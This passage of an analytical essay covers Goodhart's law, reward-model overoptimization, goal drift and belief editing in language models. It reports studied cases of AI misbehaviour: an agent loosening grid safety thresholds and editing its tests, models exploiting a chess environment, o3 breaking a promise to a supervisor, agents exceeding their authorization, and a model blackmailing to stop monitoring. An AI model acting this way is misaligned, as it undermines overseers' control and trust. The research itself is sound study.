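The shopping agent has to keep referring to the right person when its ontology changes, just as the diamond-making agent has to keep referring to its programmers. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that if the rule is to ask a parent, someone has to define "asking" and "parent".

Suppose the agent's first model contains a single thing called "the owner", which sends messages and eats fruit. A better model distinguishes the person from the account that sends the messages. If the agent matches the old concept to whatever best explains the messages, it may settle on the account. It will still follow the rule "get what the owner wants", but the mistranslation has made the learning process riggable, because the agent can now log in and order apples from itself.

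"Wants" can split in the same way. Kanwal and Tran distinguish short-term wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and values, which can conflict. An owner might crave a banana after resolving to eat only local fruit. If the agent's first model had a single variable for what the owner wants, the learning rule may not determine whether the agent should follow the craving or the resolution. The agent can ask, but the owner's answer may depend on how hungry they are.

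## A fixed reward model and a system that keeps improving

The shopping agent kept learning what its owner wanted for as long as it worked. A simpler method for developers of language models is to collect people's judgments once, train a second model to predict them, and use its predictions as a fixed score for the language model to maximise. Nothing the language model learns can change how that score is calculated, so U stays fixed. But the results can get worse as the language model gets better at finding options that score well.

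### New options, same goal

Suppose designers can measure a quantity x, and they tell an agent to make x as large as possible. What they care about equals x up to 10 and 20 − x beyond that. Many drugs work roughly like this, helping up to a certain dose and doing harm beyond it. At first the agent knows only of options with x up to 8, and then it learns of options with higher x.

| Agent knows of options up to | Option with the highest x | Its true value | Best true value available |
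|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 12 | 12 | 8 | 10 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| 30 | 30 | −10 | 10 |

U never changes. The agent's world model improves, and the agent correctly uses what it has learned, but the designers end up with −10 instead of 8. If they had tested the proxy on every option up to 10, they would have found no fault. An agent with the right goal would have gained from the same discoveries by choosing option 10 instead of option 8.

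A proxy can be slightly wrong everywhere without doing much harm. If x were never more than 1 away from the true value, the option with the highest x would be worth at most 2 less than the best option. The chosen option might be worth 1 less than its score and the best option 1 more than its score, but the best option's score can't be higher than the chosen one's. In the table, the error is zero up to 10 and reaches 40 at the last option. The argument therefore holds only if the proxy gives high scores to some options it is badly wrong about, and the agent learns how to reach them. If the proxy were badly wrong only about options with low scores, the agent would never choose them.

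### Four ways for a proxy to fail

In 2018, Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. One of them, regressional Goodhart, occurs when the proxy and the target are imperfectly correlated. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a coach who drafts basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidate is probably better than average but probably not the best. A better world model does little harm here. A coach who learns of more candidates may fall further short of the best available player, but will usually still get a better player than before.

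In extremal Goodhart, optimisation takes the agent outside the range where the correlation held, as it did with x. *Embedded Agency* considers this harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because the system's behaviour changes sharply as it scales up. Learning about new options makes the problem worse almost by definition.

Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the target are correlated but changing one doesn't change the other. An example in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* fits this definition. A coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid and is scored partly on how few outages occur. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces outages but makes the grid more dangerous. An agent that knew less about the causes of outages could not have done this.

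*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes adversarial Goodhart as adversaries trying to game the chosen proxy. The coding agent does something similar when it modifies the simulator that tests its code so that the code keeps passing. It can do this only if its world model includes the test. A better world model can therefore worsen extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart, and designers who tested a less knowledgeable agent may have seen none of the three.

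### Rare but enormous errors

How badly optimizing a proxy goes depends on how large the proxy's errors can be. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a very simple model in which the proxy is the target plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, so that enormous ones are extremely rare, the paper finds only a very weak form of Goodhart's law. If enormous errors are more common than enormous true values, it finds a strong form, in which the highest-scoring options tend to be worse as their scores rise.

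Suppose true values are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the proxy is usually within 1 of the true value, but for one option in a million it overstates the value by between 100 and 1,000. An agent that picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 options will almost certainly encounter none of these badly overrated options and will get something worth nearly 10. An agent that picks from ten million options will find about ten of them and choose the one with the largest error. Its choice will be worth about 5 on average, the same as a random pick.

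### Optimising against a frozen reward model

Language models are a real example. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer a person would prefer. They then optimise the language model to get high scores from the reward model.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens if this optimisation goes on for too long. Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores, which they called gold scores, as the truth. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with this model and used most of them to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then froze each proxy and optimised a language model against it.

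They did this in two ways. In reinforcement learning, they adjusted the language model. In best-of-n sampling, they left the model unchanged, had it write n answers to each prompt, and kept the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n is very close to the example with x, because the only change is in how many options the proxy scores.

With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell as optimisation continued. To measure how far the optimised answers had moved from the original model's, Gao and colleagues used d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. These curves fitted the gold score R:

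Best-of-n: R = d(α − β × d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β × log d)

The constant α determines how fast the score rises at first, and β how strongly it bends back down. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 (round numbers, not the paper's). The best-of-n score then peaks at 1.0 when the developers choose from about 150 answers, and falls to 0.66 when they choose from 60,000. Halving β would double both the height of the peak and the distance at which it occurs. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

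Larger proxy reward models did better. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly with the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, α could stay the same for every size, while β fell as the proxy grew. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

Gao and colleagues interpret the results using the four variants. If the proxy score were just the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, and both averaged zero, the expected gold score would be

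proxy score × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

If the gold score and the proxy's error had equal variances, half of any improvement in the proxy score would be real. The gold score would still rise whenever the proxy score did, so regressional Goodhart alone can't explain why the gold score falls. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, a proxy might learn from its training data that longer answers are better, and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. The paper considers its models too weak to use adversarial strategies, and warns that the curves may break down for systems that can.

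A more capable system doesn't necessarily exploit its proxy more. Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. In these experiments, the harm came from searching harder for high scores, and the larger model's greater knowledge didn't add to it. However, they explored this only briefly, with two model sizes, and neither model was likely to discover anything like the thresholds of an energy grid.

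### How far a fixed set of judgments can go

Some later methods train the language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments replacing the gold score. Correcting for the length of answers didn't remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse. Removing the explicit U therefore doesn't help if the comparison data stay fixed.

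Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. They conclude that the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence that the developers allow between the optimised model and the original. The dependence on M comes from a simple fact about selection. In their mathematical model, answers have independent true values that follow a normal distribution, so M comparisons provide information about at most 2M answers. The best one can do is to pick the best of those, and the expected maximum of many normal draws grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number.

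To test this, they used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score when the labels had no noise, and about 95% or 96% when they did. Growth in proportion to M, or to its square root, fitted much worse. (For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root did about equally well.)

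By this formula, 500 times as many comparisons would increase the achievable improvement by only about 40%. Doubling the improvement could require going from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend letting K grow only in step with log M, since optimising further risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Their gold standard was again an AI model, and they selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training the language model. They leave tests with human preferences and training for future work.

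### Replacing the reward model along the way

Developers can also collect new judgments during training. As the language model changes, people compare its latest answers, and the developers train a new reward model on those comparisons. Gao and colleagues work out what their curve implies if k reward models each cover an equal share of the total distance d. The final gold score for reinforcement learning would be

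R = d(α − β × log d + β × log k)

For example, if α is 1, β is 0.5 and d is 10, the gold score would be about −1.5 with a single frozen reward model and about 5.4 with four reward models in succession. These figures come from a derivation, not an experiment, and the derivation assumes that α and β stay the same for each new reward model and that the distances add up. It can't hold for arbitrarily large k. The gain comes entirely from the β term, so refreshing the reward model wouldn't reduce regressional Goodhart.

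How far the system moves between updates also matters. If the agent that maximises x had discovered options up to x = 12 before anything higher, the designers would have seen the true value drop from 10 to 8 and could have corrected the proxy. An agent that went straight from x = 8 to x = 30 would have reduced the true value by 18 before the designers learned anything was wrong, and some such losses can't be undone.

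*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* proves its results only for objectives that designers specify before the agent learns about its environment. It suggests three ways continually updating the objective could do better: people could react to what the agent does, the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and it could learn about people's wishes from the environment. In March 2026, the paper still listed as an open question when such updating can prevent catastrophe.

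Refreshing the reward model means U is no longer fixed in the narrowest sense, because each new model scores the same answers differently. But the human preferences that all the reward models are meant to predict can stay fixed. By the goal-preservation argument, an agent that wanted only a high score from its current reward model would have a reason to resist the next one. If it instead treated each reward model as evidence about those preferences, it would welcome a better one, as the shopping agent welcomed answers from its owner, because refreshing would correct its beliefs about the goal. However, new judgments help only if the system hasn't manipulated the people who make them.

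### Whether developers should limit optimisation

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that developers can't avoid the problem by specifying goals more carefully. People's wishes are too vague and dependent on context to write down completely. Even a perfect objective wouldn't produce a model that perfectly satisfies it, because developers train models of limited size on limited data and stop before finding the best solution. There will always be a gap between what developers intend and what the system does.

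Maier and colleagues then apply the results about rare errors, which show that optimisation stays useful if the gap between the objective and the true goal has thinner tails than the true goal, meaning that enormous errors are rarer than enormous true values. They consider this unlikely for general-purpose AI, since the gap can grow in any of the many directions that the objective leaves unconstrained. They call the strong form of Goodhart's law a "plausible default" and conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation, since nobody can tell in advance where it becomes harmful.

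Gaps between the specified objective and the intended one occur in practice. An agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to circle endlessly, collecting rewards instead of finishing the race. Reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1, told to win against a chess engine, often exploited flaws in the chess environment once they inferred that they couldn't win legally.

The argument is convincing that a gap will exist, but less so about its tails. The mathematical results cover particular families of distributions, and not knowing which one applies isn't evidence for the worst one. The claim that the turning point is impossible to locate is also too strong for some settings. Gao and colleagues could predict where their gold scores would peak for reward models of different sizes, but they had a gold standard to measure against, which developers of a general-purpose system don't have.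 It is also unclear where to set the limit. Maier and colleagues suggest stopping early enough to leave a safety margin, but that is hard to do without knowing where the turning point is.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* supports their pessimism with a stronger theorem, under which a safe proxy requires an astronomical amount of information. Describing one safe outcome might take terabytes, and the designers would need to describe millions or billions of them, because any particular outcome will probably turn out to be unattainable. But the basic theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Reward models do generalise to some extent. Aouad and colleagues' reward models improved answers even on prompts that weren't in the training data. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* extends its theorem to groups of similar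 outcomes that share a value, and argues that the number of groups a designer would have to describe could still be in the billions. Whether that applies to real systems depends on how well their reward models generalise to situations unlike any that people have judged.

Instead of stopping early, the designers could set a limit by scoring every option above 8 as exactly 8. An agent that knew of every whole number up to 30 would then have no reason to prefer 30. If it chose at random among the options tied for the top score, the average true value would be about 0.7, which is better than −10 but much worse than 8. To get 8, the designers would also have to tell the agent to prefer familiar options. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a penalty for moving away from the original language model had much the same effect as stopping early and didn't raise the gold score for a given distance.

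### Is human value fragile?

Yudkowsky has long argued that human value is fragile, meaning that leaving out even one important part of it could make the future worthless. A superintelligence that understood everything about happiness except boredom might fill the future with repetitions of one perfect experience. If he is right, almost any mistake in a fixed goal would be disastrous once an agent became powerful enough.

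In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls extremal Goodhart the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument for this. The argument is that a slightly wrong utility function may be a good guide among familiar options, but an extremely powerful agent searches a much larger space, where the function's correlation with the true utility function breaks down. The highest possible score is then no evidence that an option is good, so we should expect the option to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter, which most people would consider worthless.

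Carlsmith doesn't think the argument is airtight, because it needs a much fuller account of when and why the correlation breaks down. The example of the ten million options included one. The freaks' errors were enormous and unrelated to the options' true values, so the agent's choice was no better than random. If the proxy had been within 1 of the true value for every option, searching all ten million would have done no harm.

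The argument also seems to prove too much. Nothing in it is specific to AI, and people's values differ too. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with a future of perfect experiences in simulated worlds, which Yudkowsky considers a catastrophe. If any difference in values is fatal under extreme optimisation, nearly everyone else's ideal future would be worthless to you, and so might the future you would choose after a book slightly changed your mind. Carlsmith thinks many people's ideal futures would be far better than that. If so, either the correlation between similar values doesn't always break down, or people's values converge when they reflect on them. The first would weaken the argument about AI as well, but the second might not.

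Carlsmith also points out that people with different values have never had to trust each other with unlimited power. They live together partly because laws, incentives and the power of others restrain them. On this view, much of the danger comes from assuming a single agent that optimises everything unchecked. He acknowledges that this is less reassuring if AI upsets the balance of power. Several AI systems with different wrong goals could also leave people no better off than one.

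In a later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith accepts for the sake of argument that value is fragile when an AI pursues long-term outcomes and optimises for them extremely hard, but he denies that a safe AI has to do this. Developers could aim for systems that follow instructions and reject certain actions, whatever the outcome, such as resisting shutdown. Such a system's motives could be imperfect in many ways and still be good enough, much as an image classifier can be reliable without agreeing with people about every picture.

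This is a good answer to the claim that every goal must be exactly right. But a rule against certain actions also has to cover situations that nobody foresaw when writing it. Carlsmith acknowledges that a system with some long-term goals might find a harmful strategy that its rules don't quite exclude, and a better world model would give it more strategies to choose from. He thinks it is extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems with alien motives to reject opportunities for power, though he is more optimistic than Yudkowsky that this could work.

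### The cost of a fixed mistake

The Goodhart-style argument depends on the goal staying fixed, because an agent that had stopped caring about x wouldn't have chosen 30. The argument therefore doesn't show that a fixed goal is impossible. It also means that value drift and Goodhart's law are competing explanations when a system's behaviour gets worse as it learns. They call for different remedies, since protecting U from change would help against drift but would preserve a mistake in U.

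A mistake in a fixed goal can do more harm as an agent learns, even if it did none at first. The harm depends on how wrong the proxy is about the options that score highest, how hard the agent searches for them, and whether anyone can correct the proxy in time. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the result was a lower score on a test, but a mistake like this on the energy grid could cause a catastrophic blackout.

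## Language models whose beliefs or goals shift

Gao and colleagues could identify the U they were optimising because it was a separate reward model. The language model they trained against it has no such separate part, only billions of numerical weights, none of them labelled as a goal or a belief. It is therefore unclear whether such a system has a goal that could stay fixed, or what anyone could measure to find out.

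### Whether training produces fixed goals

In 2022, a LessWrong user asked why people who write about advanced AI assume that it will have a fixed goal. The goal-preservation argument explains why an agent with a fixed goal would protect it, but not why training would produce such an agent.

According to one reply, which attributes the idea to Yudkowsky, goals start out unstable and become stable because an agent that keeps working in one direction achieves more. The reply compares an agent with changing goals to Alice, a woman who turns into a werewolf at every full moon. She keeps turning a switch on as a human and off as a werewolf. If she becomes capable enough, the human may chain up the werewolf, or the two may agree on a compromise and stick to it. Either way, her goal becomes stable, though it may not be the one she started with.

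Another reply is that the danger doesn't depend on a fixed goal, because an agent whose aims keep shifting would still find resources and influence useful. Writers assume a fixed goal partly because it makes agents easier to analyse.

A third commenter thinks that training produces many values, each guiding behaviour in some situations. When the system meets a situation that its values don't cover, it may adopt a new value, and the old values limit how far the new one applies. A person might use utilitarianism to choose a charity, for example, but reject it when following it would mean killing someone. Such a system would change its values in ways that are mostly acceptable under its existing ones.

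These predictions are about different systems. Alice needs to be able to reorganise herself, which a language model usually can't do while it works on a task. If today's models turn out to have no fixed goal, that would support the third commenter's description of them, but it wouldn't refute the prediction about more capable agents.

### The same choices from different beliefs and values

Even if a model has beliefs and values, its behaviour may not show which has changed. Taylor, building on an idea from the researcher Abram Demski, uses this as a further argument against a clean division between the two.

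Suppose an agent thinks that two worlds are equally likely. Action a is worth 4 in the first world, action b is worth 3 in the second, and each is worth 0 otherwise. The expected utilities are

a: ½ × 4 = 2 and b: ½ × 3 = 1.5

Now make the first world twice as likely as the second, and halve every utility in the first world:

a: ⅔ × 2 = 4/3 and b: ⅓ × 3 = 1

Both expected utilities have fallen by a third, so the agent still prefers a. It would also make the same choice as before between any other actions, because its choices depend only on the product of probability and utility in each world. An observer who saw only those choices could not tell that the agent's beliefs and values had both changed.

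This works only if utilities can depend on the world as well as the outcome. Taylor's formula leaves this implicit, since the new utility is written as a function of the outcome alone but is calculated by dividing by a number that depends on the world. If the actions instead paid four coins and three coins, and a coin were worth the same to the agent in both worlds, then halving the utilities in the first world would also halve them in the second, and the change in the odds would affect some of the agent's choices. The delivery robot was like this, since a dry parcel was worth 1 to it in any weather.

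How much a language model values an outcome may depend on what else is true of the world. For instance, it might care less about completing a task if the task is only a test. To separate the model's beliefs from its values, researchers have to change one of them deliberately or look inside the model.

### Goals given in a prompt

A model's weights normally stay the same while it works on a task, but its context, the text it has read and written so far, changes. Most studies of "goal drift" test whether a growing context causes a model to depart from a goal in its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives at the start.

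Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models from 2024 in charge of a simulated investment fund. The prompt set one of two goals, either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies the model invested in. The model then received emails and news articles that favoured the other goal but didn't order it to switch. The drift score measures how much less of the budget went into stocks that suited the assigned goal than in a run without this pressure. A model that invested 80% of its budget in suitable stocks without pressure and 60% with it would score 0.2.

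When the prompt simply stated the goal of maximising profits, the models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. A stronger prompt telling them to ignore emissions completely nearly eliminated the drift. In a harder test, the models had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of seeking profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its new investments in any of 240 runs, though after the longest profit-seeking phases it sometimes sold slightly too few of its old stocks.

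To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless filler of the same length, and the model drifted much less. When they instead replaced the model's earlier responses with random strings, drift increased with the number of strings. They take this as suggestive evidence that models drift by imitating their earlier behavior. But a model that copies random strings can't buy any stocks, so it gets the maximum drift score without pursuing any goal. A high score may therefore mean that the model has stopped working properly rather than changed its goal.

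In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with models from 2025 and found almost no drift from pressure alone. They then let these models take over a fund that GPT-4o mini had been mismanaging for 30 steps. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B generally continued the drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a version where the goal changed, most models recognised the right goal but didn't fully act on it, buying the right stocks with new money but keeping the wrong ones they already had.

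Some of this was probably misunderstanding. GPT-5 mini often fell short when the prompt didn't say that its instructions covered stocks already in the portfolio, but not when the prompt said so. The clearer wording probably changed the model's belief about what the task required.

Menon and colleagues also rewrote the system prompt after 15 steps, changing the model's instructions from maximising profits to minimising emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently carried on as before, so their behaviour was stable but no longer followed the goal in their prompt. A version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons at length before acting usually switched to the new goal.

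A goal in a prompt can also conflict with values from training. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave three coding agents a series of 12 tasks and a rule to follow throughout. In one experiment, the rule told GPT-5 mini to save time by not rechecking a user's login before sensitive operations, while comments in the code argued for better security. The model followed the rule at first, but by the ninth task it broke the rule in every run. When the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed, the model drifted little from the rule.

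Saebo and colleagues conclude that the models hold values such as security more strongly. This is plausible, but a difference in beliefs could have the same effect. Some of the comments looked like official notices forbidding what the rule required. An agent that wanted to do what the company wanted might conclude that the company had changed its policy, and might more readily believe a notice demanding more security than one demanding less. We can't tell from the number of violations which explanation is right. However, a second model that reviewed the agents' work found that GPT-5 mini had planned its violations, so GPT-5 mini hadn't simply forgotten the rule.

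Two other studies use the word "drift" for something different. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) counts the runs in which an agent goes beyond what its task authorises, for instance by searching a manager's mailbox to improve a routine email. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 92% of the tasks and overstepped in 57% of its runs. This was usually avoidable, since 86% of the tasks had at least one run in which a model succeeded without overstepping. The most common violation was collecting too much data early on, so the agents seem more likely to have given the limits too little weight from the start than to have changed goals during the task.

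In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how a model's manner changes during long coding sessions. They copied the context at various points and added an unrelated question to each copy, such as which programming language the model liked best. In a fresh conversation, a model might reply that it has no preferences, but after hours of coding it might choose Python. On a scale from 0 to 3 for how much the answers sounded like the usual assistant, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 lower after a real session than after equally long filler. The shift often appeared early and didn't grow steadily, and one short reminder restored the usual manner in nearly all the models tested. The model's stated preferences had changed, but a change so easy to reverse is weak evidence that its values changed.

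All these studies can detect a change in behaviour, and some can rule out particular explanations for it, but none was designed to detect an ontology change.

### Opinions before and after fine-tuning

Training changes a model's weights, so it could change beliefs, values and concepts at once. Developers usually fine-tune a model on examples of good answers before they train it on people's preferences.

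Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed four small open models through both stages, asking them 550 questions, such as whether to stop immigration, on 11 topics. GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or be neutral towards the topic.

Most of the change came from the first stage, and it depended on the training examples. When a Llama model with 3 billion parameters trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, mostly within the first 9% of training. The same model became more supportive of immigration when it trained on Alpaca, a set of artificial instructions and answers, although neither collection was meant to teach opinions about immigration.

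Bhatia and colleagues call the changes from the second stage minimal, which understates some of their results. One method, SimPO, raised the probability of supporting action on climate change by 0.27, whereas fine-tuning on Alpaca had raised support for immigration by 0.15. The ordinary preference data contained little that would change the models' opinions, because the better and worse answers usually took similar positions. When the researchers made pairs of answers that took opposite positions, some methods changed the models' opinions much more. PPO, which penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, still changed them very little until the researchers weakened the penalty. Bhatia and colleagues also point to a 2026 follow-up on Google's Gemini, which reports that fine-tuning on examples is the main source of Gemini's safety properties too.

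These results show when a model's answers change, but not why. A model might become neutral about immigration because its values changed, because its beliefs about the effects of immigration changed, or because it learned to avoid taking sides. The last explanation seems most likely for WildChat, since its answers came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid controversial questions. To tell the first two apart, researchers would also have to ask what effects the model expects immigration to have.

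### Changing a belief on purpose

Researchers can get around the duality problem if they can change a model's beliefs without changing its values. One method is synthetic document finetuning, in which another AI writes thousands of articles, memos and textbook passages that treat some claim as true, and researchers continue training the model on them.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used this method to give a Llama model with 70 billion parameters 24 false beliefs, one at a time. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. The model used this temperature in code for a smart oven and took it into account when estimating how much bakeries spend on maintenance. It also defended most of the false beliefs when another AI argued against them over several turns. Stating the claim in the prompt was less effective, because the model often gave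 it up under pressure.

The method worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance used this rule to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to find mistakes in a text. The model may not have had a single probability for the claim that could go into an expected utility formula. Slocum and colleagues studied only factual beliefs and didn't measure whether the model's values also changed.

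In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) edit a model's beliefs to investigate its goal. During training, an automatic grader scores a model's answers. A model whose goal is to satisfy the grader behaves just like one whose goal is to do what its developers intended, as long as the grader rewards what they intended. To tell the two apart, the researchers trained two copies of a model on documents with opposite claims. In one set, the grader rewards completing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. The other set reverses these preferences.

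Both copies then faced a task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could finish the work only by using it. The researchers ran the test on an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, both from a training run without safety training. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards completion | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
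|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version followed the grader rather than OpenAI's leadership, and did so far more consistently than the early version. A model that followed the leadership would have broken more promises in the second column, not fewer.

The researchers first gave models documents about only one authority's wishes, but the models drew further conclusions from them. For example, one model that had learned to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership would want to obey the law, and adopted the style. That inference is harder to make when the documents describe two authorities who disagree.

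Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on three versions of another model, gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. The method usually identified the right authority, but the version trained to please users seemed to favour the grader in three of four evaluations.

In tests of coding style, o3's preference for the grader over other authorities grew during training, while its preferences among users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law changed much less. This suggests that the o3 result isn't just due to the late version absorbing the documents better, since that should have affected those other preferences too.

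This is better evidence of a change in goals than the trading simulations, because the researchers varied the model's beliefs and measured its response. But it doesn't show that the model's final goal changed. A model might want the grader's approval for its own sake, or it might have learned that approval helps it achieve something else, such as avoiding modification. In the second case, U could have stayed the same while the model's beliefs changed. Højmark and colleagues count both cases as reward-seeking.

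### When the edited belief is shallow

The method also assumes that the documents change the intended belief and little else. Jose and Stastny (2026) give reasons to doubt this in *Shallow Beliefs*. They started from the finding that a model that learns to cheat on coding tests can go on to misbehave in unrelated situations. A training prompt that calls the cheating acceptable can prevent the wider misbehavior. Jose and Stastny asked whether already believing that cheating was acceptable would protect a model in the same way.

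The researchers trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 56,000 documents that described cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests. By the usual measures, the model adopted this belief. It spoke well of cheating, defended this view in debates and was more approving of its own cheating. The researchers then rewarded it for solving 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so it had to cheat to pass. Afterwards they measured its behaviour in other situations, including one where it could use blackmail to stop a system for monitoring it from being introduced.

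The documents made the misbehaviour worse. The four runs with documents had combined scores between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five without them had scores between 0.25 and 0.36. If the documents had no effect, those four runs would get the four highest scores by chance only once in 126 times. Putting the claim in the training prompt still kept misbehaviour close to the level of models that had never learned to cheat.

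The model's statements about cheating therefore didn't predict how learning to cheat would affect it. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than override an old one, such as the link between cheating and being a bad AI. In a separate test, documents linked cheating to particular ethical opinions, and models that learned to cheat then adopted those opinions, as intended.

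Even before the model learned to cheat, the documents had made it more willing to interfere with the monitoring system, although other measures of misbehaviour didn't rise. They were meant to change one belief, but they also affected behaviour in a situation unrelated to coding tests. Similarly, the early version of o3 broke fewer promises after reading either set of documents, perhaps because both sets drew attention to honesty. Comparing two copies of a model removes only the side effects that both share.

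It is also unclear what changes when a model begins to misbehave in general. *Social Priors* (2026) describes the idea that later training selects among many characters that a model learned from the text it was first trained on. If so, a small amount of training might bring out a different character without changing any character's goals. The change in behaviour could be just as dangerous, but describing it as one goal gradually turning into another would be misleading.

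### Reading a concept from inside the model

Researchers can use a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, instead of relying on the model's behaviour. A truth probe, for example, calculates a weighted sum of this activity, with weights learned so that the sum is high for true statements and low for false ones. The weights define a direction in the model's internal space.

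Slocum and colleagues trained such probes on ordinary true and false statements, then tested them on the false beliefs they had implanted. Except for the most implausible claims, the probes usually classified the implanted belief as true and the real fact as false. The model's internal activity therefore supported what it said about cakes. But when the researchers trained a probe specifically to find implanted falsehoods, it detected most of them and missed only the most plausible. The model may have represented the falsehoods this probe detected differently from ordinary facts, though it didn't necessarily disbelieve them.

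Probes can also reveal things that a model doesn't mention. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's study of Claude Fable 5, a model from 2026, in which probes showed that the model distinguished between training tasks that were easier and harder to cheat on, and that this distinction grew stronger during training. Suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and reduced the reward it earned. This is evidence about how the model uses a belief about grading, but like the experiments on o3, it leaves open whether the model wants reward for its own sake.

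To detect an ontology change, researchers would need to check whether an old probe still works after further training. Slocum and colleagues trained their probes after editing the model's beliefs, so their experiment doesn't test this. A direct test would be to train a truth probe on the original model and apply it, unchanged, to the edited one. If the probe still recognised ordinary truths but now classified the claim about cakes as true, the most likely explanation would be a belief change. If the old probe failed on everything but a newly trained one worked, the model would still distinguish truth from falsehood but represent the distinction differently. If no new probe worked either, the model might have lost the concept, or might represent it in a way that such a simple classifier can't detect.

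The difference would matter if designers defined U with a probe, for instance by rewarding an agent whenever a "diamond" probe was active. Further training could make the direction the probe reads respond to glass, and the agent would then pursue glass even though U hadn't changed. The designers could retrain the probe on their original labelled examples after every update, but it might still end up detecting pictures of diamonds rather than diamonds themselves.
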